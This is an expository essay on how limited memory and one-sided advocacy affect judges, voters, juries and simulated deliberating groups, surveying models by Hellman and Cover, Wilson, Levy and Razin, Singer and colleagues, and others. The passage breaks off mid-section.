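Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire only people whose two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant, phones the first firm and hires anyone with at least ½ there makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. Letting the applicant choose which firm to phone and requiring a score of at least ⅔ cuts the error rate to 16.7%, and no other rule does better. The required score is higher because the applicant will always choose the firm where they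 performed better.

A random check sometimes does better than any fixed rule. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and deserves the post if at least two went well. The employer asks the applicant to name two that went well and tosses a coin to decide which one to phone. The only undeserving applicants who can pass are those with exactly one good job, and they pass half the time. The employer therefore gets 3 in 16 applicants wrong, compared with 4 in 16 under the best rule without a coin toss.

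Some error is unavoidable with one speaker and one check. Suppose an employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both of their previous jobs, but can phone just one of the two firms. If a good report from that firm is enough to get hired, an applicant who did well only there can claim to have done well in both and be hired too. A rival who knew the applicant's record could remove the error by telling the employer which firm to phone.

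### A judge with three states of mind

A juror in a long trial hears everything but remembers little, unlike the judge discussed so far, who hears little but remembers all of it. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) models the juror's problem using a finite automaton with m states, which must choose between two hypotheses after a very long run of observations. The automaton has too little memory to keep count of the observations.

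They found the lowest possible error rate. It takes a simple form if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and every item of evidence points to one or the other and is right with probability ρ:

lowest error = 1 / [1 + (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(m−1)]

With items that are right 60% of the time, the best judge with three memory states is wrong 30.8% of the time, however long the trial lasts. With five states the error rate falls to 16.5%, and with nine it falls to 3.8%. A judge who could keep a running count would eventually make almost no mistakes.

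The best way to use three states looks odd at first:

```
            guilt item: rarely          guilt item: always
            ----------------->          ----------------->
  INNOCENT                    UNDECIDED                    GUILTY
            <-----------------          <-----------------
          innocence item: always      innocence item: rarely
```

An undecided judge shifts toward guilt or innocence with each piece of evidence. A judge who has reached "guilty" stays there when given more evidence of guilt, and also ignores nearly all evidence of innocence. The error rate after a very long trial depends on how often such a judge responds to contrary evidence.

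| Chance that a contrary item moves a judge who has reached an end state | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36.8% |
| 10% | 31.6% |
| 1% | 30.9% |
| Never | 40.0% |

A judge who is undecided when the trial ends has no basis for a verdict. A judge who reacts to all the evidence spends nearly a third of the time in the undecided state. Ignoring most contrary evidence keeps the judge in the end states, where a verdict has some basis.

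But ignoring all contrary evidence in an end state would be a mistake. A judge who never leaves an end state has in effect decided on the first item alone, and that item is wrong 40% of the time. If the judge occasionally leaves, two things favour the truth. From the undecided state, the judge moves towards the truth 1.5 times as often as away from it (0.6 against 0.4). The judge is also 1.5 times as likely to leave the wrong end state as the right one, because contrary evidence is more common in the wrong one. These factors multiply, so in the long run the judge spends 2.25 times as long in the right end state as in the wrong one.

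The judge must choose at random which evidence to ignore, because counting off every hundredth item would itself take memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for some problems a judge with only two memory states who tosses coins is almost always right, while any judge without coins does little better than guessing, even with a million states. Randomness matters less when memory is large. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given problem a fixed number of extra bits of memory can make up for the lack of randomness.

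### First impressions

Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (working paper, 2003; revised version in *Econometrica*, 2014) used the same kind of model to explain why people cling to their first opinions. The decision-maker doesn't know when a decision will be due but expects plenty of evidence first. Wilson proved that with three or more memory states, the best policy is to leave the two end states only very rarely. This policy is the best the memory allows over a lifetime of evidence, though it looks like prejudice over a short stretch.

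The judge with three states starts undecided and, after reaching an end state, counts only one contrary item in ten. Suppose three items arrive, one pointing to guilt and two to innocence. The judge ends up at "guilty" 81% of the time if the item for guilt comes first, and never if it comes second or last. A judge with a perfect memory would favour innocence whatever the order.

An advocate facing such a judge would want to speak first. In Hellman and Cover's model and in Wilson's, nobody chooses what the judge hears, so both leave open how much an opponent could reduce this advantage. Extra memory helps in a short hearing. A judge with nine memory states who starts in the middle must hear four more items for one side than for the other to reach an end state, so with only three items, the order makes no difference. In a very long hearing, the advantage passes to whoever speaks last, because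 even a stubborn judge eventually leaves the state that the first items led to.

Two such judges can also hear the same evidence and move further apart. Suppose each has five states, from "surely innocent" (1) to "surely guilty" (5). One starts at 2 and the other at 4. They hear four items that cancel out: one for innocence, two for guilt, and another for innocence. The first judge moves to 1 after the first item and most probably stays there. The second goes to 3, back to 4, up to 5, and then most probably ignores the last item. If so, each ends up surer of the view they started with.

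Wilson connects this with an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave the same studies on capital punishment to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. Nearly all the students became more convinced of their original view. This is a form of *myside bias*, the tendency to find, state or credit arguments for one's own view more readily than arguments against it. Reading a few studies in one sitting can hardly fill anyone's memory, so Wilson's explanation applies only if the students already had a habit suited to a much longer stream of evidence and used it here.

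### Evidence too weak to bother with

When items differ in strength, Wilson's judge uses only the strongest kind on each side. Suppose one item in ten is strong and right 80% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. After a very long trial, a judge with three memory states who treats all items alike is wrong at least about 27% of the time, while one who uses only the strong items is wrong about 6% of the time. Weak items do harm because each can move the judge out of a state that took strong evidence to reach.

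The choosy judge also needs a long trial, because in a hearing with a dozen items there is a 28% chance that no strong item turns up. The judge would then have to guess.

A judge who ignores weak evidence can also end up far from the answer that all the evidence supports. Eguia and Hu (2024), in *Voter polarization and extremism*, model voters who choose how many memory states to have and find each additional one burdensome. News suggesting that times are normal arrives constantly, while news suggesting a crisis is rare but striking. Sufficiently impatient voters ignore the ordinary news once they have seen a striking item. Most of them end up supporting an extreme policy, some on the left and some on the right, even when a perfect reasoner who took in all the news would conclude that the moderate policy is best.

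### Naming the strongest item

Two opposing advocates who can each make one point would do much of this filtering for the judge, since each would pick their strongest point. This can fail, as in the earlier example with weights of 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and how often it fails depends on how the weight is spread among the arguments.

Suppose a town must decide whether to close an old bridge. Five considerations have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each favours either closing the bridge or keeping it open. One advocate names the strongest reason for closing it, and the other names the strongest reason for keeping it open. The judge sides with the heavier reason.

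A judge deciding whether to close a bridge hears only the strongest reason from each side. If the reasons for closing it weigh 5 and 3 and the reasons for keeping it open weigh 4, 2 and 1, the judge hears 5 against 4 and closes it. The full set of reasons also favors closing, by 8 to 7. If the 5 is the only reason for closing, the judge still hears 5 against 4 and closes the bridge, although the full set now favors keeping it open, by 7 to 5. The judge can't tell the two cases apart because the reasons heard are the same in both.

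The judge is wrong in 6 of the 32 ways of dividing the five considerations, all of them cases where the side with the 5 has nothing else, or only the 1 or the 2 besides. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the judge would never be wrong, because each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. If all five weights were equal, the strongest items would always tie, and the judge would again toss coins and get 15 cases wrong, as with the television reports.

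A judge who knows the five weights can recognise the doubtful cases, because all six mistakes occur when the judge hears 5 against 4. If the other side answers the 5 with a 3 or less, the 4 must be on the same side as the 5, and together they outweigh everything else. After hearing 5 against 4, the judge should still side with the 5 but will be right only five times out of eight, so it's worth asking for more. If each advocate names two items instead of one, the judge makes only two mistakes on average. These come from ties, where 5 and 2 face 4 and 3 and the judge never hears the 1 that would decide the case.

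Both advocates must also know which of their points is strongest, because one who misjudges this wastes the only chance to speak.

### Voters who remember only recent years

In *Political social-learning* (Levy and Razin, 2025), the judges are voters who remember the last few years well and nothing before them. The advocates are two parties, each with a favourite policy. The parties propose policies instead of presenting evidence, and voters get their evidence by seeing how the winner's policy works out.

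In a small example, policy L is worth 4 to voters and policy R is worth 2. Voters learn what a policy is worth when they live under it, and guess 3 for one they can't remember. A party gains one point from winning office and one point if its favourite policy goes into effect. Voters also care about other things, such as the candidates' personalities, so a party with a worse offer sometimes wins. Its chance of winning is 1 in 3 if voters think its offer is worse by 1, and 1 in 6 if they think it is worse by 2.

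1. Voters who remember both policies know that L is better by 2. If the party that likes R offers R, it has a 1 in 6 chance of gaining two points, or 0.33 on average. If it offers L as well, it has an even chance of gaining the one point for office, which averages 0.5. So both parties offer L.
2. After enough terms of L, nobody remembers R. Voters guess that R is worth 3, only 1 less than L. Offering R now gives a 1 in 3 chance of two points, or 0.67 on average, and the parties offer different policies again.
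3. This lasts until the party offering R wins, which takes three elections on average. One term of R shows voters how much worse it is, and both parties return to L.

If voters remember five terms, each round of consensus lasts exactly five terms and the whole cycle lasts eight on average. Voters live under the better policy for seven of those eight terms. They keep repeating the same mistake because, while the parties agree, voters no longer get the kind of evidence that led to the agreement.

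In Levy and Razin's model, the parties settle on one policy for good if voters have unlimited memory. It may be the wrong one if results are noisy, because a run of early bad luck under the better policy can turn voters against it permanently. Voters with short memories also sometimes settle on the wrong policy. In simulations where voters remembered five terms, consensus was practically always on the better policy when results had almost no noise, but only 72% of the time when results were very noisy.

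Levy and Razin offer the model as one reason why American politics has swung between division and agreement. Polarisation in Congress was high at the start of the twentieth century, fell in the 1930s, stayed low until the late 1970s and has risen since. This timing fits the model awkwardly. Consensus in the model lasts about as long as voters' memories, so some four decades of low polarisation would require long memories, but the studies that Levy and Razin cite find that voters ignore anything beyond the recent past.

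The parties in this version can't choose which years voters look back on. In an earlier draft, *Short-term political memory and the inevitability of polarisation* (Razin and Levy, 2021), each party shows its own supporters a selection of past terms, and no opponent shows them the rest. One party represents the old, who can recall a longer history, and the other represents the young. If the old remember far enough back, their party can always find enough terms that were all alike, from which its supporters learn little about the alternatives, so it can go on offering its favourite policy. The party of the young has only recent terms to show and has to move to the centre more often.

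But forgetting can help voters when the world changes. Suppose R becomes the better policy while both parties are offering L. Outcomes under L don't reveal the change. Voters with long memories may stick with L for a very long time, even if they know such changes happen, because L still looks better on balance. Voters with short memories forget why they rejected R, try it again and discover that it now works. Levy and Razin proved that if changes are rare, then for some values of the policies, forgetful voters who don't know the world can change live under the better policy more of the time than voters who remember everything.

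## Does advocacy help a group whose members forget?

A voter who has forgotten why a policy failed may find out again the next time a party tries it. But deliberating jurors rarely learn anything new from outside the room, and any point one of them makes may cause the others to forget something else.

### How the simulation works

Singer and colleagues adapted their model from the one in *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018). In the earlier model, the weights of a member's reasons add up. The later model builds arguments from propositions, such as the colour of the defendant's shirt, that may prove nothing alone. Each simulated case has 100 propositions. The program randomly picks 100 sets (400 in some runs) of one, two or three propositions and makes each set an argument for guilt or innocence. Most arguments are weak and a few are strong. Members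 can use an argument only if they hold every proposition in it.

Everyone in a group follows the same rule for speaking and the same rule for forgetting.

| Rule | What the member does |
|---|---|
| Random sharing | States any proposition they hold, picked by chance |
| Influential sharing | States the one that would most shift the balance of everything said so far, towards either side. If none would shift it, states any. |
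| Biased sharing | States the one that would most shift that balance towards their own current view. If none would, states one that does their view no harm, or says nothing. |
| Random forgetting | Drops any proposition, by chance |
| Weight-minded forgetting | Drops the one whose loss would change their belief least |
| Coherence-minded forgetting | Drops one that plays no part in any argument. Failing that, drops the weakest one against the view that all their propositions support, and failing that, the weakest one for it. |

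Speakers weigh a proposition against everything the group has said, including things they have since forgotten. Singer and colleagues compare this to reviewing the literature before publishing. The assumption is slightly odd for a jury, because it implies that jurors read a full record of the discussion before speaking but never before making up their minds.

The members also differ from Hellman and Cover's three-state judge, who keeps only a conclusion. The members keep some of the evidence and work out their conclusion again whenever they lose an item. A real juror might still think the defendant guilty long after forgetting the evidence.

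Because propositions work in combination, even a sensible rule can discard useful information. A juror with a full memory who forgets the least weighty propositions first will forget that the defendant wore a blue shirt before anyone mentions that the criminal wore a red one, because the first fact has no weight without the second. A speaker who shares the most influential propositions first won't mention the blue shirt either while there is anything more telling to say.

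Singer and colleagues simulated groups of 25, 50 and 100 members who could each remember 5, 10, 20, 50 or all of the propositions. They ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. One member spoke at each step, and the main score was the percentage of members on the side of the full-information answer after 1,000 steps.

### Five items and room for three

The effect of each forgetting rule is easiest to see in the earlier model, which has simple weights. A juror who can remember three items holds +3, +0.6 and −2, where a plus sign points to guilt. The juror then hears −1.5, followed by −1.2. The five items add up to −1.1, so the full-information answer is innocence.

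| Forgetting rule | Drops after hearing −1.5 | Drops after hearing −1.2 | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-minded | +0.6 | −1.2 | 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, innocent (right) |
| Coherence-minded | −1.5 | −1.2 | 3 + 0.6 − 2 = +1.6, guilty (wrong) |

The coherence-minded juror counts each new item before deciding what to drop. Both times, the four items together still point to guilt, first by 0.1 and then by 0.4, so the juror drops the new item, which supports guilt least. If −1.5 and −1.2 had arrived together, the five items would have pointed to innocence and the juror would have changed sides.

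The order of the evidence therefore matters a lot to this juror. If the three negative items came first, followed by +0.6 and +3, the juror would drop both positive items and end at −4.7. A weight-minded juror keeps +3, −2 and −1.5 whatever the order.

A juror who forgets at random drops one of four things after each of two new items. That makes 16 equally likely paths, and 10 of them lead to the right verdict.

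Weight-minded forgetting is not always right. With the weights 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, it keeps the 3 and two of the others, so the juror convicts even though all five weights sum to −1. In the polarisation paper, Singer and colleagues raise a stranger objection, using the example of Ada, who has room for four reasons. She holds reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and 6 and 8 against it, so she disbelieves it by 1. Then she hears a new reason of strength 5 in its favour and believes the claim by 4. But the new reason is the weakest, so she drops it and goes back to disbelieving. Just before she forgets it, Ada can see that she is about to be wrong because she will know less.

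Coherence-minded forgetting avoids this problem for Ada, who would drop the 6 against the claim and go on believing it. But it gives an awkward result for Cada, who has room for seven reasons. She holds reasons of strength 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for a claim and 7 and 6 against, so she believes it by a margin of 1. When she hears one more reason of strength 0.5 in favour, she must drop the 6 to make room, and this weak reason raises her margin to 7.5. Singer and colleagues reply that coherence is only one virtue among several, and that a more sensible rule could apply it only to beliefs that already have good support, or weigh it against strength. They tried a rule of each sort.

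Coherence-minded groups usually split. In the polarisation runs, each group had 50 members who spoke at random, and each member could remember seven of 500 reasons. Groups that forgot at random came to hold identical reasons after 3,633 steps on average, and weight-minded groups after 794. Only 36 of 1,000 coherence-minded groups ever did so. The others typically divided into two camps, and the members of each camp grew surer of their view and came to remember the same few reasons for it. Under the two softened rules, the group still split in 68.4% and 49.3% of runs.

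### When nobody forgets

In the polarisation runs nobody chose what to say. *Don't forget forgetting* added the choice. With 25 members, 100 arguments and unlimited memory, the three ways of speaking gave very different results after 1,000 steps:

- 88% of members were right on average under influential sharing.
- 77% were right under random sharing.
- 63% were right under biased sharing.

Influential sharing brings out the weighty evidence first. Random sharers take longer because they keep repeating themselves. A member who has heard 90 propositions and shares one at random is unlikely to pick the one that nobody else knows. Even a perfect discussion would sometimes miss the right answer, because on average about seven of the 100 propositions are unknown to every member at the start.

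Biased sharers do worst because they withhold evidence against their own view. In an example with two jurors, positive numbers are evidence of guilt and negative numbers are evidence of innocence. Tom holds +4 and −2, and Ruth holds −3, so their combined evidence favors innocence by 1. Tom believes in guilt and speaks first, sharing his +4. Ruth now has +4 and −3, so she believes in guilt too. Neither will now mention their evidence of innocence, and both wrongly vote guilty. If Ruth had spoken first, she would have shared her −3, Tom would have changed his mind, and both would have correctly voted not guilty.

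Influential sharers can't get stuck like this. Tom shares +4, Ruth answers with −3 because it's her strongest evidence, Tom adds −2, and they agree on innocence.

The random remarks that biased speakers make when they run out of favourable ones don't seem to explain the result. Singer and colleagues had such speakers stay silent instead, and over 1,000 runs these groups did about as badly.

After 1,000 steps, every group of biased sharers with unlimited memory was also unanimous, either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the 63% is in effect the share of these groups that were right. Roughly as many of the groups that shared at random were entirely right. Their average is higher mainly because the remaining groups were still divided.

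Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, so social psychologists advise people to speak up when they have something to add. These results fit that advice, but it works here only if people add weighty points, whichever side they help.

### When everyone forgets

When Singer and colleagues limited the members' memories, the ranking changed. The table gives the percentage of members who were right after 1,000 steps, averaged over all group sizes, memory sizes and numbers of arguments. The paper reports the first row and the gaps between rows. The other figures are calculated from these and are accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

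| | Random sharing | Influential sharing | Biased sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forgetting | 57.1 | 59.0 | 65.2 |
| Coherence-minded forgetting | 68.1 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Weight-minded forgetting | 72.5 | 71.8 | 68.9 |

If members forget at random, biased sharing beats random sharing by 8.1 points and influential sharing by 6.3. If they forget in either of the more sensible ways, biased sharing is again the worst of the three, by 1.0 to 1.6 points under coherence-minded forgetting and 2.8 to 3.5 points under weight-minded forgetting, while random and influential sharing are too close to tell apart.

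How members forget matters more here than how they share. Switching from random to weight-minded forgetting gains a group 15.4 points if its members share at random, but only 3.7 if they share with a bias.

Singer and colleagues explain that forgetting has large long-run effects because a key fact that everybody has forgotten cannot come up later, whereas one that nobody mentions this time still can. Even when members forget by a sensible rule, the group can lose facts that many of them held, because members who follow the same rule tend to drop the same items. Something similar may happen when language models hold a discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of them lost 22% to 72% of the facts most critical to the question by the last round.

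This explains why groups lose evidence, but not why biased speakers should cope best when members forget at random. Singer and colleagues offer no mechanism for that. Two explanations seem plausible, but both are conjecture.

First, biased sharing turns a slight majority into a unanimous one. A member with a tenth of the evidence is right a little more often than not, so a group usually starts with a small majority on the right side. If speakers argue for what they believe, most speeches favour the majority's view, which wins over some of the minority, and then even more speeches favour it. If each of 25 members were right 55% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 69% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because some cases mislead most members at once. A group with good memories can do better than follow its first majority by pooling the evidence,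 but a group that forgets at random loses the evidence too soon, so following the first majority may be about the best it can do.

The second possibility is that biased speakers make one another forget less. Every new proposition pushes out an old one, and under random forgetting a decisive fact is as likely to be lost as a trivial one. Biased speakers withhold whatever hurts their view, so they introduce fewer new propositions. On this account, the group does better because withholding that evidence does less harm than letting it displace something else.

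A modeller could test both accounts. If the first is right, biased groups should nearly always end on the side the majority favoured at the start. If the second is right, simply making members speak less often should help a group that forgets at random.

Both accounts also fit the other rows of the table. Weight-minded members already keep the strong evidence, so they gain nothing from a speaker who filters it and lose whatever the speaker hides. Coherence-minded members already tend to remember evidence that supports their current view, a kind of myside bias, and one-sided speech adds little to it.

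### Is one-sided sharing the safe choice?

Few groups know how their members forget, and Singer and colleagues point out that biased sharing does best in the worst case. Random forgetting is the worst case for all three ways of sharing. Under it, 65.2% of members end up right with biased sharing, compared with 59.0% with influential sharing and 57.1% with random sharing. Singer and colleagues suggest that this might be the start of a defence of adversarial methods in law, politics and education, but they leave that defence to other work.

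The table supports the suggestion in two further ways. First, a group that doesn't know how its members forget risks less with biased sharing, which is never more than 3.5 points behind the best alternative, while influential sharing can be 6.3 points behind and random sharing 8.1. Second, biased sharing can be the better bet even when random forgetting is less likely than the alternative. If members forget either at random or weight-mindedly, the chance of random forgetting only has to be above roughly a third. If the alternative is coherence-minded forgetting, a chance of about a fifth is enough.

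All of this assumes that memory is short. With unlimited memory, biased sharing came 25 points behind influential sharing. A group that might remember everything, perhaps because it is small, the case is simple, or someone takes good notes, would risk far larger regret by arguing one-sidedly than by sharing what is influential. The averages also combine memories of 5 items with memories of 50, so they don't show how much memory a group needs before biased sharing loses its advantage.

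The advantage is too small to notice in a single discussion, but over many discussions an extra eight members in a hundred on the right side would be well worth having. In the setting with 25 members and room for ten propositions, the best and worst ways of speaking under random forgetting were less than six points apart. The gap between biased sharing and its nearest rival was about 0.09 of a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Results vary enormously between groups, mostly because of the evidence they happen to start with, and the rules for speaking and forgetting together explain only a tiny part of the variation.

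It is less clear whether a higher average score means more correct verdicts, because the score counts individual members and a jury gives one answer. Biased sharing pushes groups towards the extremes when memory is limited, too, so fewer end up divided. If 57% of the members are right in each of 100 groups, a majority vote gets all 100 cases right. If 65 groups are entirely right and 35 entirely wrong, the average rises to 65%, but a majority vote gets 35 cases wrong. The simulated groups fall somewhere between these two examples, so the advantage of biased sharing could shrink or even reverse under a majority vote.

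A group's mistake is also harder to correct when no one dissents. After a hung jury, the court knows that something is in doubt, and prosecutors can bring the case again. A unanimous conviction looks the same whether the jurors pooled their evidence or, like Tom and Ruth, each kept back the item that would have changed the other's mind.

Short discussions suit biased sharing better. After just ten steps, its worst average is 64.3%, against 61.2% for influential sharing and 57.3% for random sharing. Over the next 990 steps, the worst average for biased sharing barely changes, while the one for influential sharing falls by two points. At ten steps, the rule for speaking explains about 3.3 times as much of the variation as the rule for forgetting. The two rules explain equal amounts at about 30 steps, and by 1,000 steps the rule for forgetting explains 79 times as much. In a group of 25, most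 members haven't spoken after ten steps, and 30 steps allow a little over one speech each. Many real meetings presumably end not long after that.

The suggestion doesn't carry over directly from the jury room to lawyers. The advocates in the model argue for whatever they currently believe and change sides when the evidence they remember changes, so once they all agree, nobody argues for the other view. A defence lawyer keeps arguing for the defence regardless and has a file to consult. This solves only part of the problem, because lawyers may also withhold evidence that hurts their side. If Tom were the prosecutor and Ruth the defence lawyer, Ruth would still state her −3 after hearing Tom's +4, but Tom would keep quiet about the −2, which only he knows. A judge who heard only the +4 and the −3 would convict.

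The largest figure in the table, 72.5% of members right, comes from groups without advocates, whose members share at random and forget weight-mindedly. That is 7.3 points more than biased sharing achieves under random forgetting. In *Should We Speak Up When We Have Something to Add?*, an essay for a general audience, Singer (2018) concluded that if a court can give jurors only one kind of advice, it should perhaps be about what to try to remember from the discussion rather than how to contribute to it.

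Such advice may be hard to follow. The simulated members know exactly what each proposition is worth to them, but a juror may hear a detail in the second week of a trial and not recognise its importance until the fifth. Designers of language-model groups also have trouble choosing which facts the group should keep. Programs can follow a memory rule precisely, but *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that neither keeping the rarest facts nor keeping the most relevant ones is a safe default.

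### Passing the strongest reasons to representatives

If members may not keep the strongest reasons, perhaps the group can have someone collect them. Berger and colleagues tested this on their 169 members, who each start with seven of the 500 reasons. They compared a single discussion among all 169 with a version in which members split into 13 separate cells of 13. Halfway through the second version, each cell gets a representative, a new participant who starts with no reasons. The representative picks a member of the cell at random, asks for the strongest reason that member holds that the representative hasn't heard yet, and repeats this until the representative has seven. The 13 representatives then discuss the question for the second half, and their views count as the outcome.

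This model has no advocates. Members and representatives say whatever they happen to pick from memory, and the representatives receive only the strongest reasons on either side. Berger and colleagues tested weight-minded and coherence-minded forgetting but not random forgetting, so their results cover only the two conditions in which biased sharing came last.

With unlimited memory, the representatives are ahead only at first, by about 4 points after five steps and 0.7 points after 30. After 100 steps the full assembly is ahead by 4.6 points, and after 1,000 steps by 6.3, because it eventually hears many weaker reasons that never reached the representatives.

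The representatives keep their lead for longer when a few reasons carry most of the weight. Berger and colleagues tested this by changing the variance of the weights while holding their average at 1. At the highest variance, 100, about 480 of the 500 reasons weigh less than 1, and about nine weigh more than 10. Someone with room for seven reasons can then hold most of the weight, if they get the right seven. At this variance the full assembly never overtook the representatives.

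When members can remember only seven reasons, the full assembly loses its advantage over the representatives. With weight-minded forgetting, the representatives do better at first, and the two groups later tie.

| Variance of the weights | Representatives' lead after 5 steps, weight-minded | Representatives' lead after 1,000 steps, coherence-minded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.25 points | 0.74 points |
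| 10 | 9.59 points | 3.59 points |
| 1 | 2.75 points | 3.11 points |
| 0.2 | 1.36 points | 4.82 points |

The smallest lead in each column could easily be due to chance.

The full assembly and the representatives tie because a weight-minded member of the assembly drops the weakest reason each time, and so ends up with much the same strong reasons as a representative who asked for them. The representatives get there sooner, but part of their early lead probably comes from extra communication. The cells all talk at the same time, while the full assembly hears one speaker at a time, and collecting the reasons takes up to 91 requests that don't count as steps. Berger and colleagues describe the comparison as biased towards full discussion, because the representatives never receive some of the evidence, but in a very short discussion it seems to favour the representatives.

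Under coherence-minded forgetting, the representatives' advantage is small but lasts. Berger and colleagues write that full discussion did better in only two of 56,000 runs. That can't be true of individual runs if the average leads are as small and noisy as the ones they report. On average, the representatives did better at every variance.

Berger and colleagues also tested whether the representatives did better than the full assembly because they had collected the strongest reasons regardless of side. The researchers made the representatives collect reasons in a coherence-minded way instead. A representative's first reason set their view, and they then asked each member for the strongest reason that agreed with it, or for the weakest opposing reason if the member had none that agreed. The results did not change significantly, and the representatives still did better than the full assembly.

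The advantage comes from restarting the discussion. Coherence-minded groups usually settle in fewer than ten steps, and after 90 steps nobody in the cells or the full assembly changes their mind. By then, each camp has dropped the reasons that might have changed its view, and has none left to offer that the other would keep. When the 13 representatives meet, they bring different selections of reasons from different cells. They start exchanging reasons again, and over the next ten steps the share of representatives who are right rises by about 2.3 percentage points.

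Keeping people apart for a while can help even when they forget nothing. In *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2024) modelled 12 jurors with unlimited memories and found that limiting communication between subgroups who know different things can make the right verdict more likely.

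## Do other simulations agree that one-sided argument can help?

One-sided speakers might help a group much as separate subgroups do, with each person preserving the arguments for one view. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning works like this. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them, a view called the *argumentative theory of reasoning*. According to the theory, myside bias saves effort because each person looks only for arguments on their own side and leaves the other side's arguments to an opponent.

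The saving depends on how well people judge each other's arguments. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) likewise states that confirmation bias does no harm as long as other people challenge and correct faulty reasoning.

The debate over continental drift illustrates the theory. Alfred Wegener's supporters had good reason to point out that the coastlines of the continents fit together. Their rivals, who thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, had good reason to ask how a continent could plough through the ocean floor. Neither side would have been keen to raise the other's point. Wegener's supporters could in turn have pointed out that radioactive material might be heating the Earth.

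Mercier and Sperber think that people show myside bias when they find and state arguments, but are fairly good at telling other people's good arguments from bad ones. Simulations differ in where they place the bias, which explains much of their disagreement. None of the models below includes forgetting, so they can't confirm that one-sided sharing does best under random forgetting, but they do show whether it can help for other reasons.

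### Looking harder for arguments on one's own side

Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*, tested Mercier and Sperber's theory by placing the bias where the theory places it. Ten simulated scientists debate two rival research programmes, each resting on five central arguments. Each programme has a strength between 0 and 1, which the scientists can't see.

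At every step, each scientist picks an argument they know and looks for an objection to it. The chance of finding one is 1 minus the argument's strength, so the weaker programme receives more objections. Other scientists can object to the objections. A central argument stands if it has no undefeated objections, and scientists prefer whichever programme has more of these arguments standing. They judge both sides by the same rule. They remember everything, but each takes in only about half of the objections colleagues raise.

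The bias affects only the search. At the default setting of 0.3, a scientist is 30 percentage points more likely to find an objection that helps their own programme, and 30 points less likely to find one that hurts it.

Unbiased groups generally came to favour the stronger programme. Biased groups tended to stick with whichever programme had more supporters at the start. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues found that a biased group behaves like an unbiased one that misperceives the strengths of the programmes. Away from the ends of the scale, their formula simplifies to:

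apparent lead = true lead + 2 × bias × (share who start in favour − share who start against)

Suppose a programme of strength 0.5 starts out favoured by nine of the ten scientists over a rival of strength 0.7. Its true lead is −0.2, but its apparent lead is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.28. On the curve that Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues fitted, about nine of the ten scientists end up backing this weaker programme, compared with about one in an unbiased group. Even a six-to-four start adds 0.12 to the apparent lead, enough to hide a small difference in strength.

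If the two camps start out equal, the last bracket is zero and the bias does no harm. This is somewhat reassuring for courts, which give each side its own advocate whatever the judge thinks at the start. But an evenly split group does no better than an unbiased one. That may be because the model leaves out Mercier and Sperber's idea that searching one side takes less effort than searching both. In the model, a biased scientist gains as much on one side as they lose on the other, so an evenly split group finds about as many objections to each programme as an unbiased group would. If one-sided search took less effort, the biased group might have time to find more.

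Mercier and Heintz suggested that shared standards of argument would also limit the harm. Mathematicians, for example, largely agree on what counts as a proof, so bad proofs are unlikely to be accepted. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues added a filter that discards some new objections, most often weak ones. It helped strongly biased groups a little, but did almost nothing when the bias was mild or the programmes were close in strength. Even the strictest filter left the starting majority with an advantage.

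Biased groups were also less divided at the end. Once everyone in a group agreed, hardly anyone found the objections that might have changed a colleague's mind, so the agreement lasted whether or not it was correct. Biased groups did not reach agreement more easily.

### Counting reasons properly

In this model, a weak objection defeats an argument as completely as a strong one until somebody answers it. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, explain why recording which argument attacks which isn't enough. If one person says that a book is in the library and another replies that it isn't because the moon is made of cheese, the reply still formally counts as an objection.

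Assaad and colleagues' framework, NormAN, measures an argument by how far it should change a listener's belief, which depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. NormAN also lets modellers vary who talks to whom and what each agent chooses to pass on. Assaad and colleagues note that most models of how opinions spread leave out reasons altogether, and that many have no true answer to check the group against.

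A group that counts opinions instead of reasons can count the same piece of evidence many times. Suppose five jurors have all seen one item that points to guilt with a weight of 3, and each also knows a different item that points to innocence with a weight of 1. Each juror favours guilt by 2, so they vote to convict, in effect counting the shared item five times. If they counted it once, the evidence would favour innocence by 5 to 3.

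Discussion fixes this if the jurors mention what only they know. Biased sharers won't, since every private item points to innocence.

Discussion can also cause jurors to overcount widespread evidence. Suppose four jurors each hold a different item worth 1 for innocence, and the fifth holds one worth 2 for guilt. Before they talk, they would acquit by four votes to one, which is right because the evidence totals 4 for innocence and 2 for guilt. If the fifth juror speaks first and time then runs out, each of the other four has evidence worth 2 for guilt and 1 for innocence, so all five vote to convict. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find that discussion usually corrects this overcounting but sometimes makes it worse.

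Poor memory makes overcounting more likely, because jurors who remember how sure they are, but not why, can't tell whether an argument is new or one they have already counted.

### Listeners who discount the other side

*The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2023) models bias in how people judge arguments, where Mercier and Sperber think it has little effect. Each simulated member stores no arguments, only a degree of belief that changes with every argument they hear. Members always argue for the side they currently favour, and the experiment varies how they judge what they hear.

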